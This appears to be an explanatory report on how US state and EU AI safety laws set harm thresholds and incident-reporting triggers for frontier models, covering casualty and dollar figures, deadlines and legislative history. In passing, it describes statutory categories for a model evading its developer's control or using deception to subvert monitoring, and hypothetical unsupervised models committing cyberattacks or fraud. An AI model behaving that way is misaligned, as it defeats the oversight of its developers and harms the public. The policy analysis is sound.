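# Severity Thresholds and Early-Warning Triggers in AI Safety Regulation

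## What a regulatory trigger is made of

A trigger is a condition that brings a legal duty or power into effect. Under AI safety laws, a company may have to publish a safety plan once it trains a large enough model, or report an accident once somebody has died, and a government may gain the power to halt a product once the danger looks serious enough. Many AI laws use severity thresholds, which are triggers based on how bad a harm is or would be. The number in a severity threshold, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, is its harm figure. An early-warning trigger is based on a sign that people can observe before serious harm occurs.

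Most of these laws concern frontier models and the firms that make them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Laws usually identify these models by training compute, the number of computing operations used to train them. California sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one.

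### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is injury, loss or damage, and realised harm is harm that has already happened. In ordinary safety talk, a hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a frayed cable or a tank of solvent. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has adapted these terms to AI. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harms it lists are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of labour or intellectual-property protections, and damage to property, communities or the environment. It defines an AI hazard as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "could plausibly lead to" an incident, and lists the same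 harms.

Incidents and hazards can also be classed as serious. A serious incident involves a death or comparably severe harm, and a serious hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident. The most severe category is the AI disaster, which disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope.

How severe a harm is therefore doesn't depend on whether it has happened. A scratched bumper is a minor harm that has happened. A chatbot that gives a stranger working instructions for a nerve agent has created a grave danger, even if he never uses them and nobody is hurt. "Fifty deaths" can likewise mean deaths that have occurred or deaths that might occur, and public argument about AI laws often confuses the two.

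These definitions are hard to apply to real events. The OECD runs a monitor that uses language models to label about 1,000 news events a day as incidents, hazards or neither. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the models also label the individual articles about an event, and the event loses its incident label if most of the articles are labelled hazards. An event's category can therefore depend on how reporters describe it.

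Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The EU's AI Act defines it in those terms, in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, and Perset and Aranda give the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if many people live nearby. The definition leaves open how to combine the two quantities. The simplest way is to multiply:

risk = probability × severity

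A fault with one chance in 1,000 each year of killing 10 people causes the same expected deaths, 0.01 a year, as a fault with one chance in 100,000 of killing 1,000. A threshold of 50 deaths covers only the second fault, because a severity threshold depends on the size of the harm, not its probability. A law that uses such a threshold must separately specify how probable the harm must be.

Some events fall short of harm but still carry information. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a pan fire that the cook smothers in time. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards. A precursor is an event or condition that tends to come before a serious accident and shares its causes, such as a socket that scorches the plug every few weeks. The scorched plug never came close to burning the house down, so it is not a near miss, but that kind of fault starts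 house fires. Many near misses are also precursors. Nobody has settled where a near miss ends and an incident begins, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's unsolved questions.

### The six parts

Every regulatory trigger specifies six things: what to measure, the level that activates the trigger, whether harm must have happened or need only be foreseeable, how strong the evidence must be, what duty follows and by when, and who decides whether the condition is met.

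Imagine a town whose smoke detectors ring in the fire station. A neighbouring town's rule is to send the fire brigade only after a fire has destroyed $50,000 worth of property.

| Part of the trigger | Smoke detector | Loss rule |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Smoke in the air | Value of the property lost |
| Level | A set density of smoke | $50,000 |
| State of the harm | Foreseeable | Realised |
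| Standard of proof | One sensor reading | A valuation of the damage |
| Duty and deadline | Brigade drives out at once | Brigade drives out at once |
| Who decides | The device | A loss assessor |

The duty is the same in both towns. The detector provides lead time, the time between the first usable sign of danger and the harm itself. It also causes false alarms, where the trigger fires but no serious harm would have followed, as when the brigade is called out for burnt toast. The loss rule avoids these false alarms, but the brigade arrives only after the fire has done its damage.

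The choice of what to measure has drawn the most attention in AI law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, treats a threshold as a rule that puts whoever exceeds a set value under more scrutiny. The quantity measured can be a property of the organisation, as when US workplace-safety rules excuse firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs. It can be a resource, such as the computing power that goes into a model, which the report compares to the emissions that require a plant to get a clean-air permit once it could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. It can be a property of the product, like the limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products. It can also be reach, as when the EU imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, but none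 of these examples counts deaths or losses.

Most such quantities are proxies, chosen because they are easier to measure than the danger itself. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) accept proxies in general, since the law uses them all the time, but argue that training compute has become a poor one. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the compute threshold that California legislators had proposed that year.

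Quantities also differ in when they can be known. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but it can test the finished model's abilities only after development. The model's effects on the public show up later still, and a death toll is known last. *The California Report* calls this "determination time" and points out that it makes little sense for a law to require a developer to handle its training data in a certain way if the developer learns only after release that the law applies.

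The level can be as low as one case. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report any occurrence of smallpox, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. A rule can also use several levels. According to the same paper, EU rules on computer failures in finance set levels for the number of clients affected (100,000), the length of the outage (24 hours) and the money lost (€100,000), among other things. Some laws describe the level in words instead of numbers, and the words can be hard to apply. Gomez and colleagues object that "serious harm to a person's health", in the EU's AI Act, presupposes a measurable scale of seriousness that developers do not have. The Institute for Law & AI expects any fixed threshold to become obsolete and wants laws to make updating quick and easy.

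A few words usually determine whether harm must already have happened. Changing "leads to" to "could plausibly lead to" removes that requirement. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025), so the definition's figure of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured refers to harm that might occur.

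Standards of proof range from very weak to very strong. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event", as Sidhu and colleagues report, so an allegation is enough. "Plausibly" requires some reason to believe the allegation. "Foreseeable and material" probably requires more, though courts would have to decide how much more. A rule that requires confirmed harm sets the highest standard. Even proof of harm may not be sufficient, because somebody may also have to show that the AI system caused it. Gomez and colleagues had this problem with psychological harm from chatbots when they tested a set of reporting criteria on ten incidents and variants of them. They could not tell from any single conversation whether the harm would have occurred without the AI, and could assess the harm only after grouping many conversations into one case.

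The duty that follows can range from filing a form to shutting down, and its deadline can depend on the type of harm. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The weight of the duty should influence everything above it in the table. A trigger that only requires a phone call can rest on weak evidence and be wrong fairly often, but it would be reckless to close a factory on the same evidence.

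Someone must also decide whether a trigger has been met. *The California Report* warns, citing earlier AI policy in New York, that a law may achieve very little if each company alone decides whether the law applies to it. Outsiders can repeat a test of a model's abilities if they have access to the model. They can check training compute only if somebody monitors the computers, and they may be unable to observe the size of a training dataset at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a finding of danger brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for danger. This is less of a concern where a separate rule already requires the developer to test, or where somebody else does the testing.

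### Four jobs for a threshold

The fire brigade has had only one decision to make so far, but thresholds play four roles for a hotel owner. The first, based on the number of beds, determines whether the fire code applies to the hotel. The second specifies which dangers the owner must prepare for, such as a fire on the stairs at night. The third determines which fires the owner must report to the authorities, and the fourth determines when an inspector may close the building.

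AI laws must make the same four decisions: who is subject to the law, which risks those developers have to manage, which events they have to report, and when a government may stop a model. A number that suits one of these decisions can fail for another. The $50,000 loss rule makes no sense for dispatching fire engines, but it is sensible for deciding which fires deserve a full investigation into their cause. The investigator loses little by waiting until the fire is out, and the threshold excludes small fires.

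Training compute is useful mainly for the first job. *The California Report* accepts it at most as an initial filter, an inexpensive way to find developers who may need closer scrutiny. It advises against using compute alone, partly because compute doesn't reflect how a model spreads through the economy. Training compute is useless for reporting because it doesn't change when a model does something alarming.

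A death toll has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. If it determined who is subject to the law, no developer would be covered until the first catastrophe. It can work before anybody dies as a description of the risks that a developer must manage, since engineers can consider whether a given failure could kill that many people. Whether it works for reporting and for stopping a model depends on the other parts of the trigger, especially whether the deaths must already have occurred and how much proof the authorities need.

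Ball and Ramakrishnan build their own proposal on a separation of this kind. Their law would cover companies based on annual spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as an illustrative threshold, and would use the duties it imposes on those companies to determine how dangerous their models are. *The California Report* takes a compatible view, arguing that lawmakers should choose a metric to fit the purpose of the rule and that no single metric suits every purpose. It also recommends that lawmakers be able to replace the metric itself when it stops working, as well as change the threshold value.

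Several AI laws already use harm figures, but not all for the same purpose. For which purposes does such a figure leave enough time to act? Where it comes too late, which earlier sign could replace it without causing too many false alarms?

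## How AI laws define catastrophic harm

The American state laws on frontier models use harm figures mainly to describe the dangers that a developer must prepare for. California's SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The harm figure helps determine which risks the framework must cover. For example, it must cover the risk that a model helps somebody release nerve gas in a stadium, but can omit the risk that a model insults a customer.

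California State Senator Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill, SB 1047, passed the Assembly 41 to 9 in August 2024 (Fortune, 2024), but Governor Newsom vetoed it the following month. Wiener's SB 53 became law a year later. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

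| Law or bill | Defined term | People dead or seriously injured | Money | Must the harm come from one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (June 2024 draft; vetoed 2024) | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million | No; for cyberattacks, related incidents add up |
| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | One "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
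| California SB 53, as enacted | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Critical harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure | No |

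The California, New York and Illinois laws now share a definition almost word for word. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly version of the RAISE amendment, repeats California's figures, causes and exclusions, as does an intermediate text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the enacted Illinois definition as "virtually identical" to the other two.

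Article 3 of the EU's AI Act instead defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products that other firms build on a model. The definition does not specify how many victims make an impact significant. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these developers adds detail by listing four risks that they should always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

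### The wording of SB 53

SB 53's definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk". In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would anticipate it, so a company can't escape the law by never having thought about the danger. Material means, roughly, large enough to matter to a decision. The definition gives an exact figure for the severity of harm, but the California Legislature attached no probability to either word. Suppose a company's analysts believe there is one chance in 5,000 each year that its model will help terrorists kill 10,000 people. That comes to two expected deaths a year. The disaster would be far above the harm figure, but the definition doesn't settle whether a one-in-5,000 chance is material. HB 3506, another bill before the Illinois General Assembly, used "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" instead, which would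 presumably have covered less likely disasters.

The risk must arise from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. It can therefore arise before release, for instance if thieves could copy the model from the developer's servers or if the developer's own engineers assign it tasks.

The developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the harm, which is a lower bar than causing it. When a terrorist follows a model's advice to make a pathogen, the terrorist causes the deaths, but the developer may have contributed to them. The New York State Legislature's original *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) held a developer responsible for harm by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable design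 or security measures could have prevented or reduced the harm. SB 53 has no such test, so courts will have to decide how much help is material.

The definition then sets two harm thresholds, and meeting either is enough. The first counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 10 deaths and 41 serious injuries would meet it, as would 51 serious injuries and no deaths. The Act doesn't define "serious injury". The second threshold requires more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count. It is less clear whether lost income counts. For example, a cyberattack that shuts down a region's factories for a week could cost billions in lost production without damaging any machines.

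The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

- It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

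This list of causes excludes many harms. A gang that directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid is supervising it, so on a plain reading the second item doesn't apply, however many people die. The July 2025 draft would have covered this attack because it listed the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Accidents are also hard to fit into the list. If a model running a chemical plant unsupervised makes a simple mistake and causes an explosion that kills 200 people, it hasn't helped anyone build a weapon or escaped anyone's control, and a mistake is not ordinarily murder or assault. New York's original text might have covered this accident, since it included unsupervised conduct that would amount to a crime of recklessness or gross negligence.

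Three exclusions follow. The first excludes risks from information that anybody can find in substantially similar form, unless the source is another foundation model (the kind of general-purpose model that frontier developers build). The second excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include military use. Under the third, a developer is not responsible for harm that its model does in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion largely repeats the contribution test.

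### Fifty people who might die

The threshold of 50 casualties refers to harm that might occur, so the duties that rely on the definition apply before any harm occurs. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model. Its framework must explain how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates to the state in writing.

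SB 53's reporting rules refer to actual harm separately, as "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". That wording would be redundant if a catastrophic risk were already a harm.

New York's original text and SB 1047 reached a similar result by defining critical harm as an event with victims and barring developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of it. SB 53 includes the risk in the definition itself and has no comparable ban on release. A developer that finds a catastrophic risk must describe and manage it according to its own framework.

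Short summaries often omit these details. A comparison chart in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reduces SB 53's definition to "50+ deaths or $1B in damages", which leaves out both injuries and foreseeability. A reader of the chart could easily think the law applies only after such harm has occurred.

The politicians involved have described the aim as prevention. Newsom wrote in his veto message on SB 1047 that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". Illinois's Senator Edly-Allen, in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, described SB 315 as putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Whether the laws achieve this depends on how good the developers' forecasts are and on what happens after a worrying forecast.

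### Where the numbers came from

The $500 million figure goes back to an early version of SB 1047, which used it in defining a "hazardous capability". The California Senate Judiciary Committee described this as a model's ability to enable certain harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. Those harms were mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and $500 million of damage from a model's own criminal conduct.

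By June 2024, the figures had moved into the bill's definition of critical harm, according to *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That version also included "other grave harms" of comparable severity, a catch-all that none of the state laws now contains. The legal blog Inside Global Tech reported that the bill passed with the same $500 million figure.

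The analysis gave a reason for setting a high threshold, but not for the specific figure. It argued that the bill would prohibit a model's use "only in extreme cases involving unreasonable risks of mass casualties or massive economic damages". The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* likewise presented the bill as a measure against "extraordinary harms". Both statements would justify a threshold of $300 million or $2 billion equally well.

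In 2025 bills, the money threshold doubled to $1 billion and a specific number of people replaced "mass casualties". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) gives the July draft's thresholds as more than 100 people and more than $1 billion. New York's bill used nearly the same figures. Illinois's HB 3506 combined the two figures with the phrase "damage to rights in money or property", which also appears in the July draft and the New York bill. The resemblance suggests that the drafters shared a template. Another Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, also used 100 people and $1 billion.

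Amendments dated September 5, 2025 lowered the casualty threshold in SB 53 from 100 to 50. For a hearing six days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared a second analysis, which lists changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". These include removing independent audits, raising the revenue threshold for large developers and lowering the maximum penalty. The list omits the new casualty threshold, which brought more risks under the law. The same amendments also narrowed the bill by shortening "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" to "single incident". The two changes may have been a trade, but the analysis contains no evidence of one, or of any calculation behind the figure of 50.

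New York and Illinois later adopted California's definition, including its threshold of 50. Because the number seems to have only one origin, the three states' agreement is better evidence that legislators value consistent rules than that 50 is about right.

### Hard cases

The exact casualty threshold has little influence on which weapons risks a developer studies, although it could matter a great deal in a rule about events that have already occurred. Such a rule would treat a disaster with 49 casualties differently from one with 51. But an analyst who studies how a model might help with a nerve-gas attack can't predict 49 deaths as opposed to 51. The estimate is more likely to run from five to 500, and the developer has to deal with the risk if the upper part of that range is likely enough to be material.

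The two thresholds also can't be combined. An attack with 40 deaths and $900 million in property damage meets neither threshold, while one with 51 serious injuries and no property damage meets the first.

SB 53 is harder to apply when the harm comes from many small events. Suppose a model, acting without supervision, breaks into 500 insulin pumps over a year and kills the 500 people who wear them. A prosecutor could describe this as one cyberattack with 500 victims, and the developer's lawyer could describe it as 500 incidents with one victim each. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so either argument might succeed. The prosecutor's case would have been much easier to make under the July draft, because the attacks look like a single course of conduct. SB 1047's rule on cyberattacks, which covered "multiple related incidents", would also have helped the prosecutor if the pumps had counted as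 critical infrastructure.

In a different hypothetical case, five hundred users who have never met each get expert help from the model to make a chemical weapon, and each kills one person with it. Even the July wording would probably not cover these deaths, because the users have no common scheme. New York's original text had the best chance of covering them, since it counted harm from a developer's release of a model and didn't require the harm to come from one incident.

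This gap may be smaller than it looks for weapons. A model that can help 500 people make a poison can probably help one of them make a lot of it, and the developer must already consider that larger attack. The gap is widest where each harm is small. If an unsupervised model defrauds 300,000 people of $5,000 each, it takes $1.5 billion in total, but each theft is far below the limit.

The single-incident rule still has a sensible argument behind it. Hundreds of millions of people use the leading models, and almost any product with that many users will eventually contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, as cars and ladders do. Without some limit, the category of catastrophic risk would include many ordinary accidents. The July wording was a reasonable compromise because it included a coordinated campaign but left out unrelated accidents. The committee's September list does not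 explain why the legislature dropped that wording.

The definition may cover the theft of a manufacturer's chip designs but omit a larger violation of privacy. If a model steals the medical records of 100 million patients and nobody is physically harmed, only the property threshold can apply. The patients still have their records, and lawyers disagree about whether personal data is property. The hospital's costs for lawsuits and notification letters may not count as "damage to, or loss of, property" either, and the fall in its share price certainly doesn't. Stolen chip designs are a stronger case because trade secrets are a recognised kind of intangible property and could be worth more than $1 billion. In both cases, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight or have escaped control.

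Slow harm can fall outside the definition for two reasons. If conversations with chatbots gradually raised a country's suicide rate, no single incident would mark the change, and the harm would match none of the three listed causes. Slowness alone doesn't exclude a harm, though. An engineered virus might take a year to kill its victims, but the deaths would all trace back to one release, which is easy to describe as a single incident.

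The EU's definition handles most of these cases more easily. It covers fundamental rights, so the theft of medical records can qualify, and it doesn't require a single incident, so scattered or gradual harms can too. But it is vague at the lower end of severity, so a European developer can't tell from it whether 20 foreseeable deaths are significant.

### Do 50 lives and $1 billion match?

One way to compare the two figures is to convert lives into money. The US Department of Transportation does this when it decides whether a safer road is worth its cost. It uses the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. The department revises this value regularly and set it at $13.7 million for 2024. At that value, 100,000 people would each pay $137 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 100,000.

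At that price:

50 deaths × $13.7 million = $685 million

100 deaths × $13.7 million = $1.37 billion

The human and property figures would match at 73 deaths. In the July draft of SB 53, the human figure was worth about a third more than the property figure, and since September it has been worth about a third less. SB 1047's $500 million corresponds to about 36 deaths. The human and property figures are fairly close, given that nobody seems to have calculated them, and a modest revision of the department's value wouldn't change the comparison.

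If courts read "serious injury" much as the department does, the casualty threshold is far easier to reach than the property threshold. The department values a serious injury, the third of six levels on its scale, at 10.5 percent of a death, or about $1.4 million. Fifty-one such injuries come to roughly $73 million, less than a tenth of the property threshold.

There may be good reasons for the mismatch. The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks, so it is a poor guide to how much worse it is for 50 people to die together than separately. Legislators may also reasonably care more about people than about property. But the comparison shows that the drop in the casualty figure from 100 to 50 changed the balance between the two figures, and that the property figure now matters mainly for disasters with few casualties.

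### Arguments for and against a high figure

The best argument for an explicit figure is that it limits what officials can do. A governor who dislikes a chatbot's political opinions can't plausibly claim that they risk causing 50 deaths, but he could more easily claim that they pose a "significant" risk. A figure also helps a company's lawyers and engineers agree on what to look for. Without one, they might spend as much effort on embarrassing answers as on pathogens.

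A high threshold also keeps the law narrow. In SB 53's findings, the legislature said it wanted to alert the public to "serious risks and harms" from the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. Other laws already deal with many lesser harms. For example, a family can sue over a single death, and the police can investigate a single fraud. A special statute is easiest to justify for disasters so large that no lawsuit could make up for them and a company might not be able to pay for the damage.

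Supporters also argue that legislators will accept a law on mass casualties when they would reject a general one on AI, but the history of these bills gives this only limited support. SB 1047 was also about mass casualties, and Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 had milder duties. It dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, the duty to be able to shut a model down and, eventually, the independent audits. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported it. The last round of amendments halved the bill's casualty threshold, and it still passed. How demanding the duties were seems to have mattered more to its success than how high the threshold was.

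Critics can reply that the threshold is less clear than it seems. The number 50 is exact, but "material", "serious injury" and "incident" are not, and a dispute about a real model would probably be over the meaning of one of those terms. The high figure also means that developers need not include a foreseeable accident with 30 deaths in their frameworks. In most other industries 30 deaths would count as a disaster, and under the OECD's definitions a single death is enough for a serious incident.

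The $1 billion property-damage threshold is also hard to correct. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. The threshold isn't adjusted for inflation either. At 3 percent inflation, it would be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years, so it will slowly become easier to reach while the casualty threshold stays the same. New York and Illinois leave more room for revision because their agencies can recommend changes to any part of the law in their regular reports.

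## Which incidents must be reported

SB 53 requires a developer to plan for the risk that a model could help kill more than 50 people, but most of its reporting requirements apply only once harm has occurred. A developer therefore usually doesn't have to tell the state about a near miss.

Under the Act, a reportable event is called a "critical safety incident". The statute, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds. One concerns a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies them has a working copy of the model.

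| Kind of incident | What has to happen | Must there be harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft or tampering | Somebody accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Yes |
| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, and this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

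Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a model that can design pathogens. Under this Act, the developer does not have to report the theft if nobody has been harmed. The theft becomes reportable if somebody uses the stolen copy to poison one person a year later.

Weight theft or loss of control must be reported if it injures even one person, and the injury needn't be serious. For example, a loss of control that breaks a warehouse worker's wrist meets the condition. Property damage counts only if it is part of a catastrophic risk, where the threshold is $1 billion, so a loss of control that destroys $600 million worth of company data but injures nobody doesn't qualify.

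The Act's wording is less clear about how much harm the catastrophic category requires, and it allows two readings. Suppose terrorists release a nerve agent in a stadium with a model's help, but the wind disperses it and only four people die. On the stricter reading, no catastrophic risk has materialised, because the toll is far below 50. On the looser reading, the developer must report, because the attack it foresaw took place and killed four people.

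Deception is the only early-warning trigger on the list. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this clause determines whether an event that precedes harm is reportable. The deception must be directed at the developer, so lying to a customer doesn't count. It must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exception makes sense because researchers provoke deception to study it, and a developer that had to report every successful experiment might run fewer of them. Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the Act doesn't specify how large an increase is material.

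### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, so it doesn't always provide a warning before harm. If a thief copies a model's weights and announces that he will use them to attack a hospital tomorrow, the danger is imminent, but nobody has been injured yet. SB 53 itself therefore doesn't require the developer to notify anyone, though the developer would presumably call the police anyway.

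Legislators may have believed the rule was broader. In its September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection illustrated the duty to alert law enforcement with the example of a developer that detects "that their model helped develop a bioweapon". An unused weapon has caused no harm, so on a plain reading this example fits none of the four categories unless the model also deceived its developer.

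Both deadlines start when an incident is discovered, which can take a long time. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A developer that relies on its own monitoring may therefore learn of many incidents late, or from somebody else.

The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Office must review what developers send and may review reports from the public. California's public-records law doesn't apply to the reports, but the Office must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting on January 1, 2027. The maximum civil penalty under the Act is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold.

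### What the legislature removed in 2025

The July 2025 draft had a wider list, as an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows.

| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft or tampering | Any unauthorised access, alteration or copying | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Same wording |
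| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | Any that occurs outside a test designed to elicit it | The same, but it must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |

The committee's September analysis describes the change as limiting certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". That is accurate for weight theft, but the July text already required harm for loss of control, and the amendment only removed property damage from the harms that counted. For deception, the amendment added a requirement of risk rather than actual harm.

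The July wording on weights was probably too broad. It covered even an employee who gained unauthorised access by opening the wrong folder, and the state would have learned little from hundreds of such reports. The legislature could have excluded these cases by limiting the reporting duty to access by outsiders, or to cases in which somebody copies the weights. Instead it required an injury, which also excludes nearly all of the serious cases.

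Senator Wiener had described the duty more broadly when the bill's revenue threshold was still $100 million. In a hearing transcript from the news organisation CalMatters, his examples of a critical safety incident include loss of control of a model and biological weapon "threats", which come before any injury. The committee had to hear the bill again after the amendments. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) records that the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed two witnesses on each side two minutes each, so the main testimony on the rewritten bill lasted about eight minutes.

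### The broader definitions in SB 1047 and New York's first text

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report a "safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. A safety incident was an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways: a model acted on its own without a user's request, the weights escaped or were stolen or leaked, important technical or administrative controls failed, or somebody used the model without authorisation to cause or enable critical harm.

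The first version of New York's RAISE Act copied most of this. It added actual critical harm to the list and, for every other incident, required "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk. Its deadline was also 72 hours.

Under either definition, a developer would have had to report the theft of a pathogen-designing model within three days, even if nobody had used it yet. The harm figures still mattered, because the increased risk had to be a risk of critical harm, but the developer only had to show that such harm had become more likely. The word "demonstrably" would also have caused disputes, because a company could say that a control failure had revealed a weakness without showing that critical harm was any more likely.

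The final RAISE Act drops this approach and adopts California's term "critical safety incident" and its definition, as Sidhu and colleagues report. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, so from January 2027 developers will have to report an incident that has injured someone to New York much sooner than to California. They will not have to report a theft to either state if it has injured nobody.

### Serious incidents in the EU

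The EU's AI Act has a lower severity threshold and a longer list of harms than SB 53. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, even if nobody lost control of the system. For example, if a doctor follows a chatbot's wrong advice on a dose and the patient dies, the EU definition covers the death but SB 53 doesn't, because the case involves no stolen weights, no loss of control by the developer, and too few deaths to count as a catastrophe.

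The Act contains two reporting duties that use this definition. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those in medicine or hiring, whose incidents are reported to national authorities. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose developers report to the European Commission's AI Office. Nobody has a mandate to combine the two sets of reports. According to the paper, the definition still leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

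Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines in days, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if the disruption is a catastrophe or follows from loss of control or weight theft and injures somebody |
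| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days | 15 days, on the same conditions |
| A death | 10 days | 15 days, on the same conditions |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days for bodily injury, on the same conditions; otherwise only in a catastrophe |

The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the kind of harm, but worse harms don't always have shorter deadlines. Developers have twice as long to report a death as they do to report a cyberattack in which nobody dies. This is probably because an attack can still spread while the developer writes its report, and a prompt warning can protect other potential victims.

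### Near misses

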